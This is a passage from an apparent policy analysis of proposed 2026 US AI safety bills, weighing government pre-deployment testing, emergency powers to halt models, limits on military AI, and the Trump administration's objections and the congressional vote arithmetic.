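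The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises strong oversight, due process and a "targeted" emergency power. But Hashim and colleagues point out that the emergency power would begin almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. During that time the secretary could stop a model without the standards and evaluators meant to inform that decision. Congress could shorten the gap by giving CAISI a temporary advisory role from the first day.

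The American AI Security Act caps how long a company can be kept waiting by letting it release its model if the NSA misses its deadline, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through. Under O'Keefe's plan, by contrast, a government system stays banned until Congress approves it. Stricter defaults for government systems than for private ones make sense if the main fear is the government's power over citizens, but less sense if a private model could help someone make a biological weapon.

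### The case against more limits

President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he also wrote in September that strong regulation would bankrupt AI companies, and House speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump sees the industry as vital to global competition and favours "self-policing". Later in September, he and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord that includes outside safety audits. His 2 June executive order ruled out using its voluntary testing framework as a basis for compulsory licensing.

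The argument about competition has some merit. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them, and a 60-day review would leave those flaws open for longer. The review would also delay attackers, unless a foreign rival had an equally good model, in which case it would delay only the American side. An exception for vetted defenders would answer much of this objection, because they could use the model while everyone else waited for the NSA to finish testing it.

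Trump's objections are mostly to limits on companies, not on the government. Against limits on the government, the administration relies on Hegseth's view that moving slowly is the greater risk. That is a stronger argument against O'Keefe's plan than against record-keeping, inspections or a ban on AI nuclear launches, which would cause hardly any delay. The administration could also argue that approving military systems one at a time isn't Congress's job, but O'Keefe's list covers the use of troops inside the country, which Congress has restricted since 1878.

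The administration also weakens its case against statutory control of private models by blocking models itself. It stopped two in June, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as in effect a formal version of this practice. If the executive is going to block models anyway, a law could at least require it to give reasons and let a court examine them. Opponents of executive power can reply that a temporary abuse is easier to end than a permanent office, and that a future president would inherit the office.

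None of these bills is likely to pass soon. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats take control of both houses in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republicans in the House. Presidents have little reason to sign a law that constrains them, so sponsors may have a better chance if they attach their limits to a budget or defence bill that the White House needs.
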